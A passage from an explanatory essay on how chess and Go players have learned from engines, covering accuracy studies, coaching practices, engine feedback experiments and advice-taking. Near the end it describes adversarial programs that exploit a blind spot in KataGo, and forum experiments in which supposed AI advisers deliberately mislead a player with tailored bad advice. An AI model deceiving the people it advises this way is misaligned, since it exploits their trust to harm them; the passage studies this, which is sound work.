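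Strittmatter and colleagues also found that players' best years had moved to younger ages, and that this shift followed players' year of birth rather than the calendar year. If a tool had helped everyone equally in 1995, players of all ages would have improved together. A shift by year of birth would fit a tool that mainly helped people who grew up with it, although better schooling or coaching could produce the same pattern. Strittmatter and colleagues think the shift happened because younger generations had gained more experience, perhaps through digital training.

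### The top twenty from 1985 to 2021

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for the effect of engines in a much larger sample of elite games. For every year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the top 20 juniors (under 20) and the top 20 seniors (over 65). They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate more than 11.6 million moves from all of these players' tournament games at normal speed, about half of them by the opponents. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level often know by heart, and everything after move 60.

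Their main measure is accuracy, which is 100% if a player always chooses the engine's move. They preferred it to average centipawn loss because losing 200 centipawns can ruin an equal position but hardly matters when a player is already winning easily.

To find out whether quality had ever jumped, they fitted models with an unknown date of change, τ. In the model that fitted best, quality is

a before year τ, and b + c × (year − τ) from then on.

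The jump is the difference between a and b, and c is the yearly improvement after the jump. The method tries many combinations of these numbers to find which dates are plausible given the data. Bilalić and colleagues let each group have its own date and compared eleven models by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting.

| Group | Correlation of accuracy with engine strength | Estimated jump in accuracy | Overall course |
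|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.75 | None | Level until the mid-1990s, rising until the early 2010s, lower in 2020–21 |
| Top 20 juniors | 0.57 | About 1999 | Rising slowly, then a jump and further gains, lower in 2020–21 |
| Top 20 seniors | 0.52 | Mid-2010s | Uneven at first, then rising |

Nearly all the plausible dates for the juniors' improvement fell between 1998 and 2000, and the result held when Bilalić and colleagues analysed White and Black games separately. Top juniors were about 200 rating points weaker than the top 20, so engines must have overtaken them earlier than the top 20. The best commercial engine reached 2712 in 2002, about the rating of the world's best player in 1985. The order in which the groups improved is therefore consistent with Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that a computer helps only players it can beat.

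But the internet and large game databases reached young players in the same years as engines. Anyone growing up far from strong clubs could study the same games as everyone else, with or without an engine. In 1991 Judit Polgár became a grandmaster at 15 years and 4 months, breaking the record Bobby Fischer had held since 1958. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Bilalić and colleagues call their own evidence about the 1990s largely circumstantial.

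A smooth curve through the top 20's yearly results turns upward in the mid-1990s, but no single year stands out. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by only about 2%, compared with more than 8% in the study of world champions. Bilalić and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the earlier study's narrower sample. So few people hold the title that one unusually accurate champion can shift the average.

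The seniors' jump is the least reliable. It began before neural-network engines were available. The number of seniors' moves in the data had also grown from a few hundred to almost a thousand by the time the jump appeared, so a less noisy sample could explain it.

### Why a correlation of 0.75 does not show cause

The correlation between engine strength and the top players' accuracy looks like strong evidence that engines taught them. However, any two quantities that rise over the same 37 years will be correlated. If each consists of a steady upward trend plus unrelated ups and downs, the correlation between them will be about

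√(s₁ × s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each quantity's variance that come from its trend. Suppose the trend accounts for 90% of the variance in engine strength and 62.5% of the variance in accuracy. The correlation is then √(0.9 × 0.625) = 0.75, even if no player ever switched on an engine. The number of homes with internet access would probably have predicted accuracy just as well.

If players' accuracy had risen fastest when engines were improving fastest, that would be stronger evidence that they learned from engines. Engines improved rapidly until the mid-2000s, when they also made a sudden leap, and then improved more slowly. Bilalić and colleagues modelled the top 20 players separately. A model with a break in the mid-2000s fit the data, but not much better than models that put the break elsewhere, including one with a fall in the late 2010s.

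The top 20 are also different people from one decade to the next. As more people take up competitive chess, the best 20 should get stronger even if nobody learns from an engine. The Go studies avoided this problem by comparing each professional with their own earlier play.

### Why neural-network engines changed Go more than chess

Bilalić and colleagues found no improvement among top chess players or juniors that they could attribute to neural-network engines, which reached players in stages. DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. In 2018, players got a similar engine they could use themselves, Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish, the leading free engine, added a neural network in September 2020.

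The main reason chess players improved less than Go players is probably that they had less left to learn. By the mid-2000s, chess engines on ordinary computers had ratings above 3000, while the best human players were a little above 2800. Chess players had trained with superhuman engines for more than a decade before AlphaZero, whereas Go players went from having no useful engine to having a superhuman one within about two years.

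The new chess engines also added little to a lead over human players that was already about 700 points. Bilalić and colleagues put the increase at less than 30 points. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) report in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* that the first version of Stockfish with a neural network was roughly 130 points stronger than the previous version. AlphaZero beat an older Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, which corresponds to a difference of about 100 points. The larger figures seem more realistic, but even 130 points may matter little to someone who already loses nearly every game. Much of the extra strength may also lie in long, exact sequences of moves, which most people can't follow, according to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025).

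Accuracy was also close to its maximum. Some of the best players had averaged 97% over a year, so they could gain at most three percentage points. Nobody has calculated the same measure for Go professionals, though Bilalić and colleagues assume theirs would be lower.

Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measured the quality of play. The Go studies scored only the first 30 or 60 moves, where most of the gains were. Bilalić and colleagues discarded the first ten moves by each player, so if grandmasters had learned better openings from Leela Chess Zero, some of the benefit would be missing from their results. The Go studies also covered professionals of all levels, not just the top 20.

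Accuracy fell among both top players and juniors in 2020 and 2021, the last two years of the data, just when neural-network engines were becoming standard. Bilalić and colleagues excluded rapid and blitz games, but they point out that shorter time limits had become common, which gave players less time for difficult decisions. Many also played tournaments from home during the pandemic, and earlier research had found that this made their moves worse, though by less than the fall in these two years. These losses could hide a small benefit from the new engines.

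### Carlsen's change of style

After winning a tournament in Stavanger in June 2019, Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013 to 2023, said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He credited AlphaZero and Daniil Dubov, a Russian grandmaster on his training team who had many ideas for sacrifices in the opening (Doggers, 2019, *Carlsen Wins 2019 Norway Chess With Round To Spare*).

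McGourty (2019) also noticed the change, writing that opponents who used to fear that Carlsen would slowly grind them down now had to expect a quick and violent attack. Carlsen gave up material for active pieces more often, as AlphaZero did. *Game Changer*, a book on AlphaZero's games, came out in January 2019 and, according to New In Chess, was presented at a tournament in the Netherlands where most of the world's best players had gathered.

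Between July 2018 and October 2020, Carlsen played 125 games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. But Bilalić and colleagues found that 2018 and 2019, though among his most accurate years, were less accurate than 2012 and 2013. Carlsen similarly named 2013–14 and 2019 as his two peaks on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Magnus Carlsen* episode, and said he had been a very different player in each.

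A player's style can change without affecting accuracy because many positions have several good moves. If an engine scores both a quiet move and a sacrifice at +20 centipawns, a player who switches to the sacrifice is just as accurate by the engine's measure, but the game that follows may be completely different. Accuracy could even fall, because sharp positions are harder for both players.

A style that gives opponents difficult problems should show up in their mistakes, but Bilalić and colleagues report only Carlsen's own accuracy, so his case doesn't settle whether AlphaZero made him harder to beat. It does show that a measure of move quality can miss something important a player has learned from an engine.

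### More draws since 2020

Newer data cover far more players but are less informative about the elite. Ben-Moshe and Genesove examined 3.9 million tournament games played at normal speed between March 2015 and November 2023. The share of draws was about 24% until early 2020 and about 28% after regular play resumed in September 2021. Draws also rose by about four percentage points when the same two players met with the same colours before and after the pandemic, so the increase was not due to a change in who was playing.

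Players' ratings hardly moved, but Elo ratings are relative, so they would hardly move if everyone improved together. Gaessler and Piezunka could detect a gain in ratings because only one region had chess computers. Go results would not show a shared improvement, because almost every game has a winner, but chess results can, because strong players draw more often. Before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew 27% of their games, and two rated 2300 drew 40%.

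Ben-Moshe and Genesove used this relation to translate ratings after the pandemic into their earlier equivalents:

earlier equivalent = 559.9 + 0.792 × current rating.

By this formula, players rated 2000 now draw as often as players rated 2144 did before, a gain of 144 points. The gain is 206 points at 1700 and only 82 at 2300.

These are very large gains to attribute to an engine that was already unbeatable before its upgrade. Ben-Moshe and Genesove have no data on moves or engine use, and they present the new Stockfish only as a possible explanation. It was released in the middle of the pandemic, when many people had months to study and play online, and that alone may have made some players stronger than their ratings showed. In March 2024 the international federation raised ratings below 2000, by 120 points at 1700, because it was concerned they had drifted too low.

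The draw rate also depends on what players want from a game. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (2026) reports that elite players draw up to 65–75% of their games and links this to engine preparation. But it finds fewer draws in a recent sample that included the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more than a draw.

The pattern across ratings agrees with Bilalić and colleagues' results. The estimated gain shrinks as ratings rise, and if that trend continued at higher ratings, the gain would reach zero at about 2690, slightly below the ratings of the world's top 20. Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted the formula only to games with average ratings between 1700 and 2300, so it can't establish that the best players gained nothing.

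## Do professionals choose when to follow an engine?

Game records show that professionals' moves improved, but not how players decide whether to accept an engine's recommendation, because official games do not allow engines. A player who questions every suggestion at home and keeps only the sound ones will play better in the next tournament, but so will one who memorises whatever the engine ranks first, because the engine is nearly always right.

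To tell whether players follow an engine selectively or always, a researcher would have to know what the player would have chosen alone, what the engine recommended, what the player then chose, and which move was better. The last is the hardest to establish, because researchers usually judge moves with an engine, and an engine can't detect its own mistakes. A much stronger later engine could show which move was better, as could endgame tablebases, which record perfect play for chess positions with few pieces.

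Engine mistakes are also rare. If an engine were wrong in one disagreement out of a hundred (an invented figure), a study would need 5,000 disagreements to collect 50 wrong recommendations. Researchers could test this faster by showing professionals a mix of good and deliberately poor recommendations and counting how often they switch to the poor ones. The large studies of Go and chess did not do this, so the evidence on whether professionals are selective comes mostly from what individual players and coaches do and say.

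### Choosing the engine's sixth move

Players choose their opening moves at home with an engine and later play them from memory. Anyone can then compare these moves with the engine's ranking, so prepared openings are the nearest thing to a public record of whether professionals follow the engine.

Speelman (2024), in *The search for less than perfection (or when -0.07 > 0.11)*, describes a position from that year's Candidates Tournament, which decides who will challenge the world champion. Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa had White against Ian Nepomniachtchi, who had just captured a pawn with his queen. Speelman, a grandmaster, ran Stockfish on the position for a minute and had it list seven moves.

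| Rank | White's move | Score in centipawns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rook to e1 | +11 |
| 2 | Queen to e2 | +2 |
| 3 | Rook to c1 | 0 |
| 4 | Pawn to a4 | 0 |
| 5 | Bishop to f5 | −6 |
| 6 | Rook to b3 | −7 |
| 7 | Pawn to g3 | −14 |

Praggnanandhaa played the sixth move. By these figures it lowered his evaluation by 18 centipawns, less than a fifth of a pawn, and left the game about level. Black moved his queen back to a5, White pushed a pawn to d5, and Nepomniachtchi, who had not analysed this, spent 40 minutes on his reply. He defended well for a while and then made a mistake. By then Praggnanandhaa was also beyond his preparation, and he missed a very difficult win, which let Nepomniachtchi save the game.

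Speelman normally has his engine display three moves and assumes that other players do much the same. A rival's helpers, hurrying through many variations, will study those three, so a sound move from further down the list may well be new to them. He thinks Nepomniachtchi had been "overly guided by the software", since any human player would want to make the rook move. On this account, both players had used an engine on the same opening, and Nepomniachtchi had followed its ranking too closely.

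However, the scores come from a one-minute search on Speelman's own computer. Praggnanandhaa's team probably searched for longer, and a deeper search may have ranked the rook move higher. If it did, he was following the engine's advice and had used the engine more thoroughly than his opponent.

Some invented numbers show when a surprise is worth its cost. Suppose the engine's first choice gives White an expected score of 0.52. The surprise gives 0.50 if the opponent has studied it and 0.60 if not. If p is the chance that the opponent has not studied it, the surprise is better when

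0.50 × (1 − p) + 0.60 × p > 0.52,

which holds when p is above 0.2. The engine helps here by showing how little the surprise gives away. Hikaru Nakamura had such a position against Sergey Karjakin in 2015. The engine scored his prepared move at exactly 0.00, because its main lines ended in a draw by endless checks. Nakamura was therefore risking nothing, and Karjakin made a decisive error at once.

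This is not quite selective reliance, because the player doesn't think the engine is wrong. The engine's score assumes the best replies from both sides, and the player expects a human opponent to miss some. In ChessMood's *How GM Ivan Sokolov transformed the Uzbek team into Olympiad Champions*, Sokolov warns about positions that the computer scores highly but a person will struggle to win. Speelman (2025) advises players to direct their engines "rather than be swept along".

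Such surprises are now common at the top. TechSpot describes another of Praggnanandhaa's games from 2024, in which he answered a famous old opening with a move that engines had long scored below the standard ones. The former title challenger Peter Leko, commenting live, had not seen it in 25 years. In *Chess 2026 Candidates First Half Recap*, an American national master writing as columbiachessclub (2026) attributes the trend to engines making solid openings so easy to learn that a player can no longer hope to refute an opponent's choice, and does better to find something unfamiliar.

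In the fourth round of the 2026 Candidates, Javokhir Sindarov put a bishop on d3 against Fabiano Caruana, although most players and the engine prefer b3. Caruana spent about 45 minutes on his next five moves and lost. Sindarov told an interviewer in FIDE's *Javokhir Sindarov* (2026) that his team had been "very lucky" to guess which openings Caruana and Nakamura would choose.

A surprise can also hurt the player who springs it. Wei Yi tried one against Caruana in the third round, and Caruana answered with natural, strong moves. The engine rated the resulting position as fine for Wei, but he did not know it. He spent 27 minutes on one move and 21 on the next, his position was lost after both, and he resigned on move 19. The recap covers only decisive games, so it can't show how often surprises succeed.

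Nakamura lost to Sindarov at the same event because he trusted his prepared material. Sindarov castled, and Nakamura thought for 67 minutes because his file of prepared lines did not include the move. He blamed his helpers and called castling "such a human move", according to Firstpost (2026). According to the national master's recap, the computer recommends castling there, which would mean the gap was in the file rather than in the engine's analysis. Caruana thinks a player has a duty to check the lines and not just click through them, ChessBase (2026) reports.

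### Training without the engine

Some coaches go further and keep the engine off for much of a player's training. Roman Vidonyak, who has worked with Sindarov since January 2025, told Shah (2026), in *Coach Roman Vidonyak*, that they had held nine training camps of 10 to 14 days each, working eight hours a day "without computer, without engine, only on the board".

Vidonyak divides a grandmaster's ability into 17 skills, including endurance and defence, and grades his students on each from C− to A+. He has made about 40,000 puzzles. Sindarov worked through almost 200 defensive positions before saving a difficult game against Caruana at the Candidates. Vidonyak says AI could not select the puzzles, because the trainer has to know the student's problems.

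He uses engines himself. He told Shah that they have helped him a lot, and that before engines only an exceptionally strong grandmaster could have composed exercises so precisely. His students therefore benefit from an engine's accuracy but have to find the answers on their own. Sindarov's opening preparation, which Caruana particularly praised, is separate from these exercises and almost certainly involved a lot of engine work.

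Sindarov won the Candidates with 10 points out of 14. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) reports that on 5 December he led the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, by two points in their title match with five games left. Gukesh also grew up with little engine use. An early ChessBase India profile says he analysed his games without an engine because he preferred to do the thinking himself. His coach, Vishnu Prasanna, told The Hindu soon after Gukesh became a grandmaster that he limited Gukesh's use of engines because the boy's "thought process is still developing". According to Open Magazine's *D Gukesh*, Gukesh had promised Prasanna to stop analysing his games with engines, which Prasanna largely avoids too.

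Both coaches seem to worry that a pupil who sees the engine's answer first never forms an opinion to compare with it, though neither suggests that the engine's moves are bad. Experiments on advice ask people for their own estimate before showing them the adviser's, and a player who begins with the engine skips that step. Speelman follows a milder version of this discipline when he watches games online. He turns the engine on for a second or so to get the score, then turns it off and tries to understand the reason for it.

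This habit could teach players to notice when an engine's advice is doubtful, or it could just make them better at calculating. The success of two players isn't enough to tell which. It also doesn't show that the method works, because nobody has compared them with equally talented children who used engines from the start. Shin Jin-seo became the world's best Go player while studying intensively with engines. Vidonyak thinks his approach is unusual and says that most elite grandmasters have only an opening trainer.

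### Can players tell when an engine is wrong?

Players are most likely to catch an engine's mistake in a type of position they know engines misjudge. A well-known example in chess is the fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down even with a large material advantage.

In the simplest fortress, Black's lone king draws against White's king, bishop and pawn on the edge of the board. The black king stands in the corner where the pawn would promote, and the bishop can't drive it out if it moves on squares of the opposite colour to the corner. A program that mainly counts material would score the position at about +400. Modern engines know this ending, but they can still overrate the attacker's chances in larger fortresses, where chains of blocked pawns keep the pieces out. The search finds no way through, but it also never reaches a final result, so the score stays high.

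A strong player can often recognise a fortress that the engine has misjudged, because the pieces in the engine's main line shuffle back and forth while the score hardly changes. The player can then check that each of the attacker's plans fails. People misjudge fortresses too, and textbooks used to include the mistaken claim that a knight could hold out against two bishops.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how a second program, trained only to beat KataGo, exposed the best-known flaw in a Go engine. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and training reinforced whatever led to wins. It learned to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, and then to surround that ring. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but doesn't, and its estimated chance of winning stays high until the attacker captures the whole ring.

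The researchers' summary, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It could win even when KataGo ran as many as ten million search passes per move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman engines convincingly.

KataGo's developer has tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. By December 2023 this had made the engine harder to beat, but a retrained attacker still won 65% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search passes per move. With sixteen times as much search, the attacker won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*. The developer added more positions in February 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another attacker then won 56% of games against the May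 2024 network, even with the larger amount of search.

The researchers also tried defences of their own. They alternated between training an attacker and training the engine to resist it, but new attacks beat the resulting engine. They also built a new Go program on a different type of network, and it was open to the same encircling trick. They found another weakness, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones for no clear reason. The newest KataGo network they tested is from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions resist.

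Professionals had been able to study with KataGo for about three years before a program exposed the flaw. They were unlikely to run into it, because such rings seldom form unless someone builds them on purpose. A player who knows the pattern can easily check for the error by counting the empty points next to the ring, since a group with none left is captured.

There is much less evidence that professionals can spot an engine's mistakes in ordinary positions. Jon Edwards did so in correspondence chess, but he had days to think and an engine to test his idea. In centaur chess, where this skill should have helped, a player's rating hardly predicted wins.

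### The dismissal of Go programs before 2016

Before AlphaGo, Go professionals rightly took little notice of the moves programs played. The best humans were about 1,800 Elo points stronger than the program Crazy Stone, so a professional who disagreed with it about a move should nearly always have kept their own.

The forecasts for the match with Lee Sedol were wrong, but they did not treat AlphaGo as just another weak program. If each game is independent and Lee's chance of winning it is p, a 5–0 score is more likely than 4–1 when

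p⁵ > 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p),

which holds when p is above five-sixths. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of about 280 points. Experts who named 5–0 as the likeliest score could therefore have believed that AlphaGo was some 1,500 points better than Crazy Stone and still have expected Lee to win every game.

Professionals had a warning before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October. But Fan was far weaker than Lee, and the games gave professionals no way to know how much the program would improve in the five months before the match. They judged it largely by how it had played in October, and so forecast its progress poorly. That is a different mistake from misjudging the advice of a machine they could examine.

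Professional Go players were at least selective about which engines they learned from. They had ignored weak programs such as Crazy Stone, but AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee left little doubt about its strength. If Lee had really had a five-sixths chance of winning each game, he would have won one game or none only about once in 300 matches. Professionals quickly began studying AlphaGo's games closely, and they later trained with Leela Zero.

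## Do weaker players use engine advice as well as professionals do?

A coach decides when Javokhir Sindarov may see an engine's answer. Most chess players have no coach and can consult a superhuman engine after every game. On Lichess, a free playing site, a button runs the engine Stockfish over a finished game, scores every move and shows what the player should have done instead. Players there use the button sparingly, and more often after wins than after losses.

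### Feedback after wins and losses

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,251 Lichess players through up to 50 rated games each against bots, programs that play on the site at various strengths. Lichess shows whether someone has analysed a game but not who did. When the opponent was a bot, the human player had almost certainly done it, so the researchers could infer whether the player had asked for feedback on each of 403,010 games.

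Players analysed 15% of their games with an engine, and 71% of players never analysed one. They analysed 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. Although they lost 57% of their games, only about two-fifths of the games they analysed were losses. Stronger players were slightly more likely to analyse a loss. A rating one standard deviation higher, about 300 points, raised the odds by 23%, which would turn a chance of 11% into one of 13%.

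To see whether the feedback helped, Riedl and Bogert scored each game for accuracy with Stockfish. Accuracy averaged 88% among these players. A player's accuracy was 0.05 points higher for each loss they had previously analysed and 0.05 points lower for each win they had analysed. Overall, the two effects cancelled out. An earlier version of the study, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, concluded that feedback on failures improves later play and feedback on successes makes it worse.

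Ordinary ups and downs in form could produce the same pattern. People tend to win when they are playing above their usual level and lose when they are playing below it. Their accuracy should therefore drop back after a win and recover after a loss, even if they learn nothing from analysing the game.

In the current version, Riedl and Bogert try to remove the effect of motivation, because a keen player may both analyse more losses and improve faster for other reasons. After this correction, the estimated benefit of analysing either wins or losses is zero. They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the engine.

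This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The correction requires variables that affect how much players use the feedback but are unrelated to how keen they are. One of the two variables the researchers chose is whether a player had used the feature before, and keen players presumably try it sooner. The correction also seems to adjust for whether the player lost the game being scored. The coefficient on that term is −5.17 points, and the paper's correlations imply that lost games were about 5 points less accurate than won ones. If so, the correction hides part of any real improvement, since players who improve lose less often. The count of analysed games also excludes every game against a human opponent.

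The claim that engine feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players is even less certain. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 for players above the median rating and 0.021 for those below it, without correcting for motivation. If the units are accuracy points, the gap widens by 0.016 points per analysed game, and the average player analysed 1.2 games. Among Go professionals, by contrast, lower-ranked players gained more.

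Riedl and Bogert also looked at the variety of openings across the site. Between late 2020 and mid-2023, Lichess released 42 major updates, and the notes for 24 of them mentioned analysis. In the 15 days after those 24 updates, variety was 0.14 standard deviations lower than in the 15 days before. After the other 18, it was 0.19 higher. The researchers take this as proof that engine feedback makes people play more alike, but a mention in the release notes doesn't show that anyone used the analysis more. The updates came about every 22 days on average, so many of the 30-day windows overlap.

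Players who had analysed more games were also more likely to repeat one of their recent openings. In *Quantifying human performance in chess*, Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2022) examined more than 120 million games and found that experts specialise in a few openings while beginners try many. A narrower choice of openings may therefore be part of becoming a better player, though it could leave the site as a whole with less variety.

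### Help on demand

An experiment can control for motivation by randomly assigning the kind of help each player gets. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran such an experiment for 12 weeks with 216 chess club members. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that the participants had at least a year of training, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150. They practised at home against an engine set to their level.

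The project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the help players received. In important positions, the program alerted players that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After the player moved, the program confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained why it mattered. One group trained with only these alerts. The other also had a button that showed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

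| | Alerts only | Alerts and button |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in important positions | Yes | Yes |
| Correct move shown after the player's own attempt | Yes | Yes |
| Correct move available before any attempt | No | Yes |
| Improvement after 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |

The figures for improvement come from Poulidis's own account in INSEAD Knowledge, *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference persisted in tests several weeks after the training ended. The percentages don't translate into Elo points, so it is hard to say how much stronger either group became. The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to train without help. Both groups improved more than club members who didn't take part, but people who sign up for a 12-week course may be keener than those who don't.

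Both groups could learn the right move in the important positions, but players with the button could see it before they had looked for it themselves. They did better in the training games but worse when they later played without help. The harm came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking about easy positions, or ones far too hard for the player, made little difference. The effect of difficulty is less certain than the main result because players chose when to ask.

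Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made the training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer games would by itself reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. Less practice could then explain a little under half of the difference between the groups.

These players understood the problem. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." But their requests for tips rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last, or one every three to four moves. When the researchers asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of the group with the button picked training with no tips, more than chose any other kind.

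Strong players overused the button as much as weak ones did. But the button reduced learning much less among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, though they still learned less with it than without it. At least for club players, this result supports the practice of coaches such as Roman Vidonyak and Vishnu Prasanna, who make their pupils think before seeing an engine's answer. It also suggests that the Lichess button may do less harm because it works only on finished games, after the player has chosen every move alone.

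### Recognising good advice

Self-control is different from knowing which advice to accept. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games. They then showed each player the opinion of either a strong player or a weaker one, and let them revise their answer. The advisers were people rather than engines, but the experiment varied the quality of the advice.

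Good advice didn't narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players' evaluations, although it could have. One reason was that weaker players lost more by sticking to their first opinion. Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* reports that the strongest players were the most likely to follow an expert's suggestion when it would help them. Foucart thinks listening to advice may be what made them good. Their skill could just as easily explain why they listened, since a strong player will see sooner why a suggestion is right.

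Experienced players of other games don't always take advice so well. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes a program that advised people as they played *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and negotiation. Novices accepted 32.6% of its suggested moves, while experienced players accepted only 6.4%. With the program's help, novices played about as well as experienced players, so the experienced players were probably turning down some good moves.

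*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) examines how users' expertise affects their trust in a program that explains its advice, and how that trust affects what they do. But neither people's trust in a program nor how often they accept its advice shows whether they rely on it selectively.

Prior skill probably matters most when a player is judging a single piece of engine advice, and study habits when the player is learning from hundreds of pieces. Engines are right so often that club players can improve without being able to judge the advice, provided they try each position before checking the engine's answer and review their losses. The gains of lower-ranked Go professionals fit this view, since they lacked a champion's judgment but played Go for a living.

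Professionals also get some of these habits from the way they work. A coach may keep the engine off, and the next tournament exposes anything a player has only half understood. Amateurs who study alone have to discipline themselves. We can only guess how much of the difference between the two groups comes from habit, because the studies of professionals did not record how they used their engines.

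### Advisers who want the player to lose

Everything so far assumes that the adviser is trying to help. In autumn 2023 members of an online forum tried a game they called deception chess, to see whether people could use advice from AI systems that might be lying. A weak player faced a somewhat stronger chess program. Three advisers, all better than the player, discussed each move with them in a text chat. One adviser wanted the player to win, and the other two secretly wanted them to lose. The advisers were not supposed to use an engine.

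The organiser managed only two games. In the first, the player was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the American scale and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. The player won, but at the end thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given much sound advice to gain trust, and had once talked the player out of an inferior queen move that the honest adviser was recommending. Later the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach an ending he thought was winning, and the others found the idea too suspicious to follow.

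The second player was new to chess, had trouble with the notation and believed that there was only one liar. A dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook in the corner. The honest one insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short, and the player took the rook and was checkmated twelve moves later. Afterwards the player said they had been sure that this adviser was lying, and when told that there was a second liar, they named the right person. The first player had won despite misjudging the advisers. Two games are too few to show how often liars would succeed, especially since the opponents differed in strength and one player was still learning the notation.

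Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, ran a simpler test on the same forum. He wrote arguments for two imaginary AI advisers, one truthful and one deceptive, and asked readers to choose between their moves. Three players, including one with an American rating of 2100, gave a final answer for the first position, and all three preferred the weaker move. Willis admitted that the two moves were close in strength.

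The second position was a clearer test, because the truthful adviser's move left White about 200 centipawns ahead and the liar's left White about 200 behind. A player with a self-reported online rating of about 1450 could question both advisers freely. They asked several careful questions, decided with 75% confidence that the liar was the honest one, and played the losing move. Either of two ideas they had mentioned themselves would have kept the game level, so the advice left them worse off than no advice would have.

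The liar had explained that one of Black's captures didn't work because White would win material. White would win material, but Black would have the better position afterwards. The player accepted the explanation and spent their questions on a different reply by Black. Even with Stockfish's evaluation, they couldn't see why Black was winning six moves into the line.

An engine makes mistakes too, but its mistakes aren't tailored to the player using it. Suppose an honest adviser and a dishonest one each recommend 40 moves and get 38 of them right (invented figures). The honest adviser's two mistakes could fall anywhere, and many mistakes do little harm. The dishonest adviser deliberately gives bad advice at the two moments when a mistake will lose the game and the player is least able to notice. The 95% success rate is therefore a good reason to follow the honest adviser, but no reason to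 follow the dishonest one.

Good study habits help less here, because a liar can also choose which variations to show and, unlike an engine, can leave the reply that refutes the move out of the main line. The player needs enough chess skill to think of the missing reply, and then has to check whether it works. Willis thought that asking the truthful adviser about Black's capture would have exposed the disagreement, though the player would still have had to decide which adviser to believe. With an honest engine, the player could have entered the capture on the board and seen the score.

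## Which features of the two games made this learning possible?

Better tools don't automatically improve people's decisions, as Shin and colleagues point out, so something about Go and chess must have helped. One possible feature is that a player can enter any doubtful move and immediately see the engine's score. Psychologists have also described general conditions under which experience produces good judgment. Go met most of them long before AlphaGo, yet professionals' openings had barely improved in 66 years.

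### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts whose quick judgments were often right, while Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how often confident judgments are wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable signs and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

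Go and chess have high validity. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a good move in a given position stays good. The only uncertainty comes from the enormous number of possible continuations. Players also get plenty of practice. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire.

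Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the action that caused it. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. He illustrated the wicked kind with an early twentieth-century physician who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The physician did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

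*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they have learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores is in a wicked environment, because the manager never finds out how the others would have done.

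Go professionals had a similar blind spot because they learned from games between people, which contained few examples of moves that everyone thought were bad. Professionals avoided the early 3-3 invasion because they believed it gave the opponent too much, so they produced hardly any results that could have proved them wrong. An engine fills this gap by evaluating moves that nobody plays.

But an engine's evaluations don't perfectly fit games between people, either. In the games that Choi and colleagues studied, an opening advantage was worth far less than the engine's win rates implied.

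### What a result can teach

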